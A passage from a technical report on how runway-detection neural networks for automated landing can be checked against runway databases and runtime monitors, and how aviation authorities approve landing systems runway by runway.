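|---|---|---|
| Parallel runway 229 m to the side | 110 px | Rejected |
| Taxiway 120 m to the side | 57 px | Rejected |
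| Surveyed coordinates 30 m off to the side | 14 px | Accepted |
| Old threshold detected 300 m before the current one | 6.5 px | Accepted |
| Database width of a 32 m runway 5% too small | 0.4 px per edge | Accepted |

The check distinguishes adjacent strips of pavement well but locates the threshold poorly, because the shallow viewing angle compresses distances along the runway. It would not reject the old position of a displaced threshold even if the database had the new coordinates.

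A full check would use all four runway corners. It could not treat their eight coordinates as independent measurements, because an error in the aircraft's position moves all the corners together. The software would need a covariance matrix, a table of how the errors vary together.

Honeywell's Runway Awareness and Advisory System, already used on airliners, makes a simpler comparison with no learned component. It checks the aircraft's satellite position against a runway database and can announce which runway the aircraft is approaching. At JFK, such an announcement would have named 13R, not the assigned 13L. The system is a precedent for using a runway database in cockpit alerts, but it provides no evidence about camera-based perception, and it depends on the satellite position being correct.

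### When both sides use the same satellite position

Comparing detected runway features with projected ones is informative only if either can be wrong without the other being wrong. *PASS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a simulation system for developing checks on landing navigation, defines visual error as the difference between detected runway features and projections from an independent pose and runway geometry. A simulator provides the exact pose, but an aircraft has only an estimate, often from satellite navigation.

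Suppose the software blends the camera's position estimate with the satellite position, giving the satellite position 80 per cent of the weight, and then checks the result against the satellite position. If the satellite position is off by 50 metres and the camera's estimate is correct, the blended position is off by 40 metres but differs from the satellite position by only 10 metres, which looks normal. Comparing the satellite position with the camera's estimate would have shown a difference of 50 metres.

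Daedalean avoided this problem in its Kalman filter, which takes only the image-based estimates and a model of the aircraft's movement. In the Florida flights, the system used GPS only to help select the runway before the landing began, so the guidance remained a source of position separate from GPS.

Spoofing, the transmission of false satellite signals, can defeat even a check by a separate camera if the false position fits the airport's layout. At San Francisco, for example, a false signal could shift the reported position 229 metres to the right. An aircraft using that position to approach 28R would fly towards 28L instead. The software would predict a runway straight ahead, and the camera would find one there. If the two thresholds were level with each other, the check would pass.

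Most false satellite positions would cause a larger mismatch. At one nautical mile, a sideways shift of 100 metres causes a mismatch of 48 pixels, well above the limit in the example. But the mismatch doesn't show whether the detection or the satellite position is wrong. If the software always rejects the detection, a false satellite signal can switch off correct camera guidance.

Jamming drowns out the satellite signals and removes the reference altogether. The software then has to continue without the check or stop giving guidance. One aim of the FAA project was to find out whether a camera could serve as a backup when GPS fails, but a system that needs a satellite position to confirm every detection would be a poor backup.

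Inertial sensors can keep estimating position for a while after the last good fix. With a drift of one nautical mile per hour, the estimate would be about 300 metres off after ten minutes. That is accurate enough to rule out a runway at another airport several miles away, but not to tell San Francisco's parallel runways apart.

### A check that needs no satellite position

*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) uses the surveyed runway in another way. A network estimates where known points, such as the runway's corners, lie in the image, and how uncertain each estimate is. The software then finds the pose that best fits all the points, projects the surveyed points into the image from that pose, and measures the remaining mismatch with the network's estimates.

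The check is possible because four corners provide eight image coordinates, two more than the six unknowns in the pose. If the errors are only normal noise, the sum of the squared mismatches, each divided by its uncertainty, follows a chi-squared distribution with 8 − 6 = 2 degrees of freedom. A sum that is very unlikely under this distribution suggests that at least one corner is wrong. The method comes from satellite navigation, where receivers use extra satellites to detect a faulty one.

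Daedalean's extractor produces six quantities for the six unknowns, so it has no spare measurements for this test. Adding more points would help, as long as they were visible.

The test also misses any error that looks like a different pose. If the network marks the corners of a parallel runway with the same dimensions, a pose shifted sideways fits them perfectly. Detecting that error requires a position from another source.

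Bruvik and colleagues therefore also calculate a protection level, an upper limit on the pose error that holds with a stated probability even if the test has missed a fault. If this limit is larger than the error the operation can tolerate, the system reports itself as unavailable. They can calculate the limit only for a defined list of possible faults, because it would be infinite if any combination of points could be wrong by any amount.

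With surveyed landmarks in view, a camera could also help expose a false GPS position. Bruvik and colleagues cite earlier work by Fu and colleagues, who treated visual landmarks as extra satellites to improve GPS monitoring.

### A runway width that was slightly wrong

The database width for runway 12R at Vero Beach was slightly wrong, which shifted the estimated distance and height but left the approach angle within 0.3 degrees of the GPS-based value. Balduzzi and colleagues do not say how far off the width was.

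An example in which the width is 5 per cent too small shows why the angle stayed steady. The table gives the result for the 32-metre runway at one nautical mile on a three-degree approach.

| Quantity | True value | Calculated value |
|---|---|---|
| Runway width | 32.0 m | 30.4 m |
| Distance to threshold | 1,852 m | 1,759 m |
| Height | 97.1 m | 92.2 m |
| Height ÷ distance | 0.0524 | 0.0524 |
| Approach angle | 3.0° | 3.0° |

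Any sideways deviation in metres shrinks by the same 5 per cent, so the sideways angle holds too.

Comparing corner positions in pixels would miss this error, but comparing distances could catch it. The camera's estimate would be 93 metres short, far more than the 10-metre uncertainty of the satellite position. The camera would also have to measure the runway precisely enough for the difference to stand out. In Florida, the GPS record showed the offset after the flight.

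The far end of the runway can also help reveal a wrong width, because the error changes the ratio of width to length. But at one nautical mile from the 2,229-metre runway, the 5 per cent error would shift the predicted far end by only about 0.6 pixels in the LARD 2.0 camera, so a detector would have to locate the far end very precisely for this check to work.

An error in the database's runway slope changes the calculated approach angle. The sign of the slope is easy to get wrong, since a runway that rises from one end falls from the other. If the database listed a 1 per cent upslope as a downslope, the calculated angle would be wrong by about 1.1 degrees.

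Official sources can also disagree. The UK CAA's *GM7 SPA.LVO.110 Aerodrome-related requirements, including instrument flight procedures* advises operators to report inconsistent figures unless the difference is insignificant, because the inconsistency may indicate an error. It adds that charts can differ slightly because their accuracy and resolution requirements differ. Software that compares two sources would need to tolerate such differences, so it could miss a small error in runway width.

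### Coordinates that were a few metres off

Bougacha and colleagues found a different data problem while labelling LARD 2.0. They started with an open worldwide database of runway corners, which they call "highly valuable but inaccurate". Its positions were usually off by a few metres, and sometimes by more where an airport had repainted its markings or the satellite imagery was misaligned.

Coordinates that fitted one image source often did not fit another. The sources place satellite photographs differently on the Earth's surface and use different ground elevations, and flight simulators simplify the geometry. A 3-metre sideways error shifts a runway corner by 1.4 pixels at one nautical mile, but by 9.5 pixels at 280 metres, where the collection's approaches end. Bougacha and colleagues considered a label unusable if a corner was off by even a few metres.

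They corrected the coordinates separately for each image source, in four steps:

1. They placed a virtual camera at a fixed height above each threshold, pointing straight down and aligned with the runway.
2. They reviewed the images by hand and discarded those without a visible runway or the required threshold markings.
3. They labelled the threshold stripes in 500 images and trained a detector to find the stripes in the rest. The two bottom corners of the detector's box gave the corners of the runway.
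4. They used the camera's known position and height to convert those pixels back into latitude and longitude.

The corrected coordinates fit the pictures, as training labels must, but they are not a new survey of the ground. If a source shows an airport five metres east of its true position, the corrected coordinates will be five metres east too. An aircraft that compared them with its real satellite-navigation position would find a mismatch even if the camera and the satellite navigation were both right.

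The original errors are also little evidence about certified aviation databases, since Bougacha and colleagues used an open one. But repainting can make any database outdated, however carefully its supplier processed the data. Zhu and colleagues designed PASS so that developers can deliberately introduce inconsistencies in the stored information, which would be hard to do safely in flight. A developer could enter a wrong width, slope or threshold position for a simulated runway and measure how large the error has to be before the check rejects it.

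## Recognising an unfamiliar airport in flight

A network that works badly at a new airport does less harm if a component called a runtime monitor detects the problem and withholds guidance. For an autonomous aircraft, Balduzzi and colleagues rate the total loss of monitoring as catastrophic and assign the monitoring function to level A, the same level as the guidance itself. They rate false alarms as minor because they assume the aircraft has another way to land.

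*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a report by EASA and Daedalean, states that any performance guarantee on new images requires checking that the input fits the distribution identified during development.

Software can easily look up whether an airport was in the training data, but it is much harder to tell whether the network works there. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by what they check and uses runway detection as its test case. The table applies this scheme to a 60-metre-wide desert runway seen at noon by a network whose training data included no deserts or runways that wide.

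| What the monitor checks | Response to the desert runway |
|---|---|
| Whether conditions are within the operational design domain | Accepts it |
| Whether the image resembles the training data (out-of-distribution monitoring) | Should reject it |
| Whether the network's output is reliable for this image (out-of-model-scope monitoring) | Should reject it only if the output is wrong |

Dario and colleagues, citing Guerin and colleagues, point out that a network can succeed on images unlike its training data and fail on images that resemble it. Daedalean's system gave mostly good guidance at Vero Beach, which was new to it, but its extractor made large errors at Brno, a familiar airport. A monitor that rejected every unfamiliar airport would have discarded the good guidance at Vero Beach and missed the errors at Brno.

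Reliability is therefore what matters for landing, but a monitor can't compare the output with the true pose in flight, so it has to use indirect signs.

### Limits on brightness, contrast and sharpness

The simplest monitors use ordinary software to measure the image itself. Daedalean's requirements for the extractor cover crops with a brightness between 30 and 140, a contrast between 25 and 95 and a sharpness above 4.5. Balduzzi and colleagues suggest rejecting images outside such limits, which developers can derive from the visual requirements or their own datasets.

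These limits on brightness and contrast can catch darkness, glare, fog or a dirty lens. They are much worse at detecting a new airport, because they ignore how the pixels are arranged. If contrast is the usual standard deviation of the pixel values, shuffling all the pixels in a crop would change neither its brightness nor its contrast. A runway with unfamiliar markings could easily have the same brightness and contrast as one from the training set.

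### Disagreement among four networks

Daedalean's main monitor uses the uncertainty that its four extractor networks report with their estimates, expressed as a variance, the square of the expected error. For a single quantity, the software combines the four results as follows:

total variance = average of the four reported variances + variance of the four estimates

The first term represents how hard the image is to measure, for example because the runway is far away. The second represents how much the networks disagree.

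Suppose the networks estimate a threshold distance of 118, 121, 123 and 126 pixels, each with a predicted standard deviation of 3 pixels. The average predicted variance is 9 and the variance of the estimates is 8.5, so the total is 17.5. If the typical standard deviation during training was 2 pixels, the normalised variance is 17.5 ÷ 2², or about 4.4.

The full score does this for all six quantities together:

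score = ‖ V_ij ÷ (σ̄_i × σ̄_j) ‖

V is the 6 × 6 covariance matrix, which contains the six total variances and describes how the errors vary together. σ̄_i is the typical standard deviation of quantity i on the training images, and dividing by it makes pixels and angles comparable. The vertical bars stand for a matrix norm, which turns the matrix into one number. Balduzzi and colleagues used a norm that gives the variance of the most uncertain combination of quantities. The system rejects the image if the score exceeds a fixed limit.

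The score can be high for a distant runway at a familiar airport, because it includes the difficulty of the image. Balduzzi and colleagues mention an alternative that uses only the disagreement between the networks. Either version can fail if the networks make the same mistake. If all four had estimated 122 pixels in the example and the true value was 105, the disagreement would be zero and the normalised variance would fall to 2.25, despite an error of 17 pixels. This could happen because the four networks share a design and training data. Balduzzi and colleagues say that a complete assessment would have to study how the networks' failures differ.

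### A test with crops that showed no runway

Balduzzi and colleagues tested the score on the validation images, which the monitor should accept, and on a set of false detections, which were crops without a runway that the detector had produced in flight. They call such crops an important type of out-of-distribution input. They report precision and recall for three limits. Recall rises with the limit, so it must be the share of runway crops that the monitor accepts, and precision must be the share of accepted crops that show a runway.

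| Limit, as a multiple of the 99th percentile of training scores | Runway crops accepted (recall) | Accepted crops that show a runway (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 95.3% | 99.1% |
| 0.66 (chosen) | 96.4% | 98.6% |
| 1.06 | 99.1% | 87.6% |

At the chosen limit, the monitor rejected 3.6 per cent of the runway crops. The examples in the report show runways that were hard to see, very distant or very close. We can't calculate the share of false detections the monitor caught from the table without knowing how many there were. If there were as many false detections as runway crops, the monitor missed about 1.4 per cent of them, and if there were a tenth as many, it missed about 14 per cent.

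The test measures whether the monitor can reject a river or a road, but not whether it can recognise that a runway is unfamiliar. The monitor may even have scored higher for accepting unfamiliar runways, because the test counted Daedalean's validation images as ones to accept, and these include approaches to runways left out of training.

If the test used all six validation sets, with about 2,000 images each, the monitor rejected roughly 430 of the 12,000 images. Even if all 430 showed the excluded runways, the monitor accepted at least 78 per cent of the images from those runways, where the extractor's errors were largest. However, the published errors date from partway through training, so the final network may have been more accurate.

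The Florida flights provide no further evidence because Daedalean had switched off this monitor, which was not fully implemented at the time. Another check, probably one on the Kalman filter's uncertainty, must have caused the system to withhold guidance on two approaches to Vero Beach. The filter can also compare each new pose with its own prediction, which would reveal a sudden jump but not a constant error.

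### Reported uncertainty and actual errors

An uncertainty estimate is calibrated if errors are as large, on average, as it predicts. For normally distributed errors, about 68 per cent should be smaller than the reported standard deviation. A lower share means that the network underestimates its errors. Balduzzi and colleagues give these shares for the network partway through training:

| Images held back | Height of vanishing point | Angle between runway edges | Threshold distance |
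|---|---|---|---|
| Random real images | 73% | 78% | 76% |
| Approaches at Buochs | 81% | 77% | 80% |
| Approaches at Valkaria, Florida | 54% | 75% | 63% |
| Approaches at Brno | 23% | 42% | 28% |
| All approaches to certain runways | 23% | 22% | 27% |

On the excluded runways, only 27 per cent of the errors in threshold distance were within one reported standard deviation. If the errors were normal and centred on zero, their true standard deviation would be about 2.9 times the reported one. The Kalman filter weights each measurement by the inverse of its variance, so it would give these estimates about eight times too much weight. Not every quantity was affected, since for two of the other angles, 70 and 78 per cent of the errors on the excluded runways were within one reported standard deviation.

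Calibration was almost as poor at Brno, with 28 per cent for threshold distance, although the network had trained on other approaches there. Collecting training images at an airport therefore does not guarantee good calibration.

An average over many runways can hide such failures. In a separate analysis of the validation images, the standard deviation of the errors in threshold distance was 0.73 times the reported value, so the reported uncertainty looked too large. But Balduzzi and colleagues had left one runway out of that analysis because its errors were clearly biased, most likely for lack of training data.

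Poor calibration also weakens the monitor, because its score comes from the same uncertainty estimates. When the networks underestimate their uncertainty, the score is too low and the system accepts images it should reject.

### Distance from the training images

Another group of methods looks inside the network. Before a network produces its output, it converts the image into a long list of numbers called features. The developer records the features of all the training images, and the monitor measures how far those of a new image lie from them. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

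D² = (z − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − m)

Here z is the list of features for the new image, m is the average over the training images, and C is their covariance matrix. Dividing by the covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training images hardly varied. Other methods measure the distance to the nearest training images, or record the range of each feature and reject anything outside it. Dario and colleagues note that most such methods were designed for classifying whole images, and very few for object detectors.

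The limit is difficult to set for airports because images of one airport probably share features and form a cluster. If the developer sets the limit using random images from the training airports, almost any new airport might exceed it, including those where the network works well. Using airports left out of training would account for how far a new airport normally lies from the others, so the monitor would reject only unusual ones.

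The distance between an image's features and those of the training images is only a proxy for pose error. Desert sand could change the features greatly while leaving the runway's edges easy to find. A slightly wider strip of pavement might hardly change the features and still cause a wrong pose estimate.

### Consistency between detected points

A monitor can also test whether the runway points the network finds fit a single pose. Bruvik and colleagues based their version of this check on receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), which satellite navigation receivers use to detect a faulty satellite.

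*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) had already adapted RAIM to runway images. Its network produces a heatmap for each corner or other known point, and the weighted average of the heatmap gives the point's position to a fraction of a pixel. The network also outputs a standard deviation for each coordinate. Training penalises errors that are large relative to this standard deviation. It also penalises large standard deviations, so the network can't avoid the first penalty by always outputting high uncertainty.

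Valentin and colleagues report that these uncertainties were well calibrated on images from the LARD collection. But they warn that a network's output can be severely wrong, with high confidence, on images unlike its training data. Their monitor therefore rejects the result if the points do not fit a single pose closely enough.

The limit still depends on the reported uncertainties. With four corners, a limit of 13.8 on the sum of squared, normalised mismatches would reject one correct result in a thousand. If the true errors were 2.9 times as large as reported, as they were on Daedalean's excluded runways, the sum would exceed the limit 44 per cent of the time. Underestimated uncertainty would therefore trigger this check often, whereas it has the opposite effect on Daedalean's score.

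This calculation assumes that the corner errors are independent, but at a new airport they may be correlated. Suppose a network follows the edges of a 75-metre-wide pavement, but the database gives the marked width of 61 metres. All the corners move outwards, almost as if the aircraft were closer to the runway. For a 2,500-metre runway seen from one nautical mile with the LARD 2.0 camera, the remaining mismatch would be less than one pixel at each corner. If the reported uncertainties were about one pixel, the check would accept a distance almost a fifth too short.

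### Error margins from calibration data

Conformal prediction measures a network's errors on a separate set of labelled images, the calibration set, and uses those errors, rather than the network's own uncertainty, to set a margin for new images. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies this margin to enlarge a runway detector's bounding boxes. The aim is for each box to contain the whole runway, because a pose estimate becomes unreliable with fewer than three visible corners.

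The method measures how far the true box extends beyond the predicted one on each side. Let n be the number of calibration runways and α the accepted risk that the enlarged box cuts off part of the runway. The software sorts the n values for each side and takes the one at position

(n + 1) × (1 − α ÷ 4)

rounded up, as the margin for that side. Dividing α by four shares the risk among the four sides. With 399 calibration runways and a risk of 10 per cent, the margin is the 390th smallest value. The enlarged box then contains the whole runway with a probability of at least 90 per cent.

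Zouzou and colleagues tested margins set in pixels and margins set as a proportion of the box. The difference matters because the runway grows in the image during an approach. For the LARD 2.0 camera, a 45-metre-wide runway is 22 pixels wide at one nautical mile and 143 pixels wide at 280 metres. A 5-pixel margin is therefore almost a quarter of the runway's width at one nautical mile but only 3 per cent at 280 metres.

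The guarantee applies only to runways that the detector finds. It does not cover missed runways or boxes around something else. Bruvik and colleagues cite related methods that set conformal margins for individual points and calculate the range of poses that fits those margins.

### Calibrating by airport

Conformal prediction needs no assumption about the shape of the errors, but it requires the calibration images and the new image to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probability of the data. Images from a new airport break this condition because they share a surface, paint and surroundings that none of the calibration images have. A developer could calibrate on 10,000 images from 20 airports, confirm 90 per cent coverage on further images from those airports, and still find far lower coverage at the next one.

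Zouzou and colleagues mention variants that remain valid under some changes in the data. These generally need a limit on the size of the change, and nobody knows that limit for an untested airport.

The developer could instead treat each airport as one calibration example. For each airport left out of training, the developer would find the margin that covers, say, 95 per cent of its images. If the new airport comes from the same random selection as k calibration airports, its required margin is equally likely to take any place in the order of all k + 1. The largest calibration margin is therefore sufficient with a probability of at least

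k ÷ (k + 1)

Eight airports would give a probability of 89 per cent, 14 would give 93 per cent and 130 would give 99.2 per cent. Reaching 99.9 per cent would require 999 airports, none of them used for training. The worst airport would also set the margin for all the others, so one difficult runway could make the boxes too large to be useful.

### Missed errors and needless go-arounds

Every monitor needs a limit, and a stricter limit causes more go-arounds, in which the aircraft breaks off the approach and climbs away. Suppose operators fly 10,000 approaches to new airports, and the guidance would be dangerously wrong on 100 of them. The table compares two settings of a hypothetical monitor.

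| | Looser limit | Stricter limit |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong approaches detected | 90% | 99% |
| Share of good approaches rejected | 2% | 20% |
| Wrong approaches missed | 10 | 1 |
| Needless go-arounds | 198 | 1,980 |

The stricter limit catches nine more wrong approaches but causes 1,782 more needless go-arounds, or 198 for each extra wrong approach caught. The looser limit might be acceptable with a pilot watching the runway, but in an autonomous aircraft each of the ten missed errors could be catastrophic.

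These rates are for whole approaches, whereas Daedalean's 3.6 per cent is for single images. A 90-second approach at six images a second produces 540 images, so the monitor would reject about 19 of them on an average good approach. If the system went around at the first rejection, it would hardly ever land. It could instead let the Kalman filter bridge short gaps and go around only after, for example, two seconds of continuous rejections.

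At an unfamiliar airport, the rejections might continue for the whole approach. A second attempt would probably end the same way, because the runway paint and the landscape would be the same. The aircraft would then need another way to land or another airport. The assumption behind the "minor" rating for false alarms is therefore weakest at small airports without landing aids.

To choose a limit on evidence, a developer needs to know how often the monitor rejects images at each held-out airport and how large the errors are in the images it accepts. No published test of a runway system appears to report both airport by airport. The LARD 2.0 benchmark of Bougacha and colleagues uses held-out airports but scores only the detectors, without a monitor. A developer can measure rejection rates without labels, but measuring the errors requires the runway's true position. LARD 2.0 includes that position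 for every image, so a developer could already measure both at its roughly 130 held-out airports, though only with synthetic images.

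## How aviation already approves operations runway by runway

Aviation authorities give two kinds of permission. An airworthiness approval accepts the design of an aircraft or its equipment. An operational approval allows a particular operator to use that equipment for a certain kind of flight, sometimes only at named runways. Approving a camera-based system one airport at a time would therefore have precedent, and the existing cases give some idea of the evidence an authority might want.

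### Automatic landing and the ground before the runway

The closest precedent is automatic landing in fog. According to the FAA's *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations (AWO)* (2018), US operators may land in category III with as little as 75 metres of visibility along the runway. An aircraft type that has passed its airworthiness tests can do this at most runways with the right equipment, but some runways need a separate assessment, mainly because the ground in front of them is uneven.

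Uneven ground matters because of the radar altimeter, also called a radio altimeter. This instrument sends radio waves downwards and times their return, and the autopilot uses the result to start the flare, in which the aircraft slows its descent just before touchdown (Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How aircraft land when pilots can't see the runway* describes the sequence). But the altimeter measures height above whatever is directly below, which may be a beach or a valley. For an aircraft on a three-degree approach that crosses the threshold at 15 metres, the reading at a distance x before the threshold is

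R = 15 + x × tan 3° − z

where z is the height of the ground relative to the threshold, and all values are in metres.

Bourret (2018), in *Irregular Pre-Threshold*, a set of comments on a proposed European rule, quotes certification guidance that describes two difficult profiles found at real airports. At a "hilltop" runway, the ground climbs at 12.5 per cent until 60 metres before the threshold. At a "sea-wall" runway, it steps up by 6 metres at that point. The formula gives these readings:

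| Distance before threshold | Level ground | Hilltop | Sea wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 25.5 m | 43.0 m | 31.5 m |
| 100 m | 20.2 m | 25.2 m | 26.2 m |
| 50 m | 17.6 m | 17.6 m | 17.6 m |

Suppose the autopilot starts the flare at a reading of 70 feet (21.3 metres), the highest flare height that Bourret assumes for Airbus aircraft. Over level ground, the flare begins about 120 metres before the threshold. With the sea wall, the reading stays above 21.3 metres until the aircraft passes it, so the flare begins 60 metres later (0.8 seconds at 140 knots) and about 3 metres lower.

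Ground higher than the threshold has the opposite effect, and a series of ridges and valleys can make the autopilot behave erratically. According to the ICAO manual that Bourret quotes, the most critical area is the last 300 metres before the threshold, out to 60 metres on either side of the extended centreline.

Specialists have disagreed about whether a general definition of irregular terrain is possible. Bourret proposed classing a runway as irregular if the ground within 400 metres of the threshold rose or fell beyond fixed limits, which at 400 metres were 6.8 metres above the threshold and 42.5 metres below it. IATA argued in *Suitability for LVO* (2022) that no general category of irregular runways is possible because a runway that suits one aircraft may not suit another.

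### Trial landings in good weather

The FAA assesses each combination of aircraft type and irregular runway. It expects different evidence depending on how much experience already exists:

| Situation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| First use of an aircraft type at any irregular runway | Four to six recorded landings outside passenger service, then usually 15 or more successful landings in normal service |
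| Same type at a second irregular runway | The same landings, generally without data recording |
| A new operator, where another operator already has approval for that type and runway | 15 or more successful landings in normal service, in weather that does not require the system |
| Automatic landing only in weather that does not require it | A check during early flights, and pilots' reports from at least the first five landings |

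Instruments record values such as radio altitude, vertical speed and throttle position during the recorded landings, typically from 300 feet until the nose comes down after touchdown. A qualified observer then checks whether the flare began at the right height and whether the aircraft touched down gently enough and in the right place. The manufacturer's own data from the same runway, or an equivalent one, can also count as evidence. The FAA withholds approval until the operator has resolved any anomalies.

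An operator's authorization lists the foreign runways the operator may use for category II and III operations in one table and American runways with restrictions in another. For automatic landings at runways with simpler equipment, the operator assesses the runways itself and should keep its own list of suitable or unsuitable ones.

Under European-style rules, the operator does more of the work. North Macedonia CAA's *LVO Approval checklist* (2026) requires operators to include their procedure for deciding which aerodromes are suitable in the application, so the authority examines the method as well as any particular runway. Under the British version of these rules, the operator can use earlier flight data, published charts or trial approaches to assess a runway. Under guidance in force since October 2025, the number of trials the UK CAA may expect depends on how complex the runway is for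 the landing system. A simulator can replace some or all of the trials if it is suitable for the purpose, according to the UK CAA's *GM9 SPA.LVO.110 Aerodrome-related requirements, including instrument flight procedures*.

These rules already apply to some camera-like equipment. UK CAA's *AMC1 SPA.LVO.110 Aerodrome-related requirements, including instrument flight procedures* covers enhanced flight vision systems that show the pilot a cue for starting the flare. If the ground before the threshold falls outside the certification assumptions and the landing area has significant changes of slope, the operator should verify each combination of aircraft type, equipment and runway. That check concerns the flare cue, not whether software can recognise the runway.

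Operational evidence for a runway can also become outdated, so the runway may need reassessment even if the aircraft hasn't changed. The UK CAA's *GM3 SPA.LVO.110 Aerodrome-related requirements, including instrument flight procedures* accepts earlier operational data only for the same runway, and only if nothing relevant has changed. The ICAO manual advises checking whether any new structure or earthwork in front of a runway affects the published terrain profile. If the effect on radio altimeters is significant, operators should receive the new profile quickly.

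### Airports that crews must know

Other approvals depend on what the pilots know about the airport. Section 121.445 of the US airline rules lets the FAA designate an airport as special because of surrounding terrain, obstructions or complicated procedures. A captain may fly there only if, within the previous 12 months, either the captain or the first officer has taken off and landed there as a crew member, or the captain has studied the airport using approved pictures. This requirement doesn't apply when the cloud base is high enough and the visibility is good enough.

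In Europe, operators sort airports into three categories. Category A airports have ordinary approaches and no unusual performance limits. Category B airports have complications such as non-standard approach aids, unusual local weather or an awkward layout, and captains need a briefing before flying there. Category C airports are harder still, so captains generally also visit as observers or train in a suitable simulator.

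Under the American rule, a pilot's qualification lasts for a fixed time, and a change to the runway does not automatically cancel it. The operator has to keep its briefing up to date, and the pilot has to adapt to the conditions at the runway. This works because pilots who have studied summer photographs of a runway can usually recognise it in winter, but a network trained on summer images may not. Familiarity with a runway is also generally weaker evidence of reliable performance for a network than for a pilot, as Daedalean's errors at Brno showed.

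### Curved and steep approaches

Some airports lie in valleys where an aircraft on a straight approach would hit a mountain. RNP AR approaches (required navigation performance, authorization required) avoid the terrain by using narrow, often curved paths that an aircraft follows with its own navigation equipment. An operator needs special authorization to fly them. The aviation authority examines the aircraft's navigation accuracy, its behaviour after failures, the crews' training and the operator's control of its navigation data.

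The data check is specific to each procedure. Under American guidance, the operator compares the path in the aircraft's database with the published one and flies it in a simulator, or in the aircraft in clear weather. When the database is updated, the operator compares the new version with the one already validated, and revalidates the procedure if the path has changed significantly. A computer can do much of this comparison because both paths consist of coordinates.

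Steep approaches need approval for both the aircraft and the airport. European rules require approval for approaches of 4.5 degrees or more that cross the threshold lower than usual. London City's approach angle is 5.5 degrees. At the same speed, an aircraft descends about 1.8 times as fast there as on a normal three-degree approach, which leaves the pilot less time to flare.

The manufacturer demonstrates that the aircraft can fly a steep approach and land safely, and the flight manual states the steepest permitted angle. For each airport, the operator then submits weather limits that account for obstacles, the available guidance and pilot training. Approval also requires the airport to have working lights that show the approach angle. London City's approach angle would fit within Daedalean's operational design domain, which extends to 8 degrees, but the airport also differs from others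 in other ways.

### Garmin's Autoland

Garmin's Emergency Autoland already chooses runways that nobody has assessed individually for it. It takes over a small aircraft when the pilot can no longer fly, or when a passenger presses a button. It then selects an airport, follows a satellite approach, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine. The FAA first certified it in 2020, on the Piper M600/SLS, and more than 2,000 aircraft now have it, according to AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026). On 30 September 2026, Epic Aircraft announced FAA certification for its E1000 AX turboprop.

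Autoland chooses a runway based on its length, distance, terrain, weather and remaining fuel, according to *Epic E1000 AX Autoland Earns FAA Certification* (Ryan, 2026). When Garmin launched the system, it also listed runway surface and obstacles as factors, and required a GPS approach with lateral and vertical guidance. The runway must have a hard surface, according to AVweb's *Garmin Announces Emergency Autoland*.

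The aircraft's manufacturer sets the minimum runway length. For the M600, Piper chose 5,000 feet (1,524 metres) as the ideal minimum but accepted 4,500 feet (1,372 metres) if there was no better choice. Twin & Turbine's *Garmin Autoland* reports a Garmin analysis in which about 75 per cent of US airports with a suitable type of GPS approach had a runway of at least 4,500 feet. Plane & Pilot's *Teaching Garmin Autoland To Think Like A Pilot* gives the total only as "thousands of airports". Nobody appears to publish a current count of eligible runways, and the number would differ between aircraft types.

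Even this system relies on work done at each runway. Specialists have to survey the obstacles and design a safe path before a GPS approach with vertical guidance can be published. Garmin requires such an approach, so its system is limited to runways where this work has already been done. The criteria also do not cover everything that matters. The factors Garmin names do not include temporary closures, although its list ends with "and more".

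The system also has to handle differences between runways that the criteria allow. Garmin added a radar altimeter because GPS altitude was not accurate enough for the flare and because, as a Garmin representative told Avionics News (2021), "not all runways are flat". The altimeter measures the aircraft's actual height above an uneven runway, so Garmin did not have to tune the system for each runway.

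The system was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a King Air lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen. It engaged automatically, and the two pilots, who were conscious, chose to let it land the aircraft near Denver. One emergency landing is little evidence of how the system would perform across thousands of runways, so confidence in it still rests mainly on testing and on the technical basis for its criteria.

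Authorities also judge Autoland as an emergency function. If nobody on board can fly, even an imperfect automatic landing is far better than none. An airline could not make that argument for using a camera-based system on every flight.

### Why a network needs more from its trials

Before the first landing, people can predict more about the systems covered by existing approvals than about a learned runway detector. An engineer with a terrain survey can calculate the altimeter reading at every point of an approach. For terrain that is marginal for an aircraft type, the ICAO manual accepts either flight trials or "a suitable analysis". Trial landings therefore check a prediction, and a surprising result indicates that it left something out.

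Some parts of a camera-based system are just as predictable. Developers can calculate how a wrong runway width changes the distance estimate, or how many pixels a marking covers. But they have no formula for calculating the network's error from a description of a new airport's grass, paint and skyline. They have to run the network on images of that airport or infer the error from results at other airports.

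Trial landings alone are weak evidence for this purpose. The FAA's most demanding case calls for six recorded landings followed by 15 in normal service. Even if all 21 succeed, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate at that runway is 13 per cent. For automatic landing, 21 can be enough because they add to an airworthiness demonstration and a physical model of how the terrain affects the altimeter, but there is no equivalent model for a network.

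Trial conditions also matter more for a camera than for radio signals and an altimeter. The slope in front of a runway doesn't change with the season or time of day, so a few landings can test its effect. Those landings can take place in clear weather because fog hardly affects the radio signals or the altimeter. Clear weather is the easy case for a camera, so twenty-one landings in one sunny week would provide little evidence of how it performs in haze, low sun or snow, or with fresh asphalt.

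A simulator would be a less convincing substitute for the same reason. Testing an altimeter requires the simulator to have the correct ground profile, but testing a network also requires it to reproduce the airport's appearance closely enough for the network to respond as it would to real images. The detector that Bougacha and colleagues trained on one simulator did poorly on images from other sources, so a developer would have to demonstrate agreement between simulated and real images.

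A network is easier to assess than a crew in one respect, because every copy of the same software gives the same output for the same image. One operator's recordings could therefore help another, provided the cameras and their installation match. Operators could also record ordinary flights with the system running but not guiding the aircraft, which could supply far more approaches than special trials.

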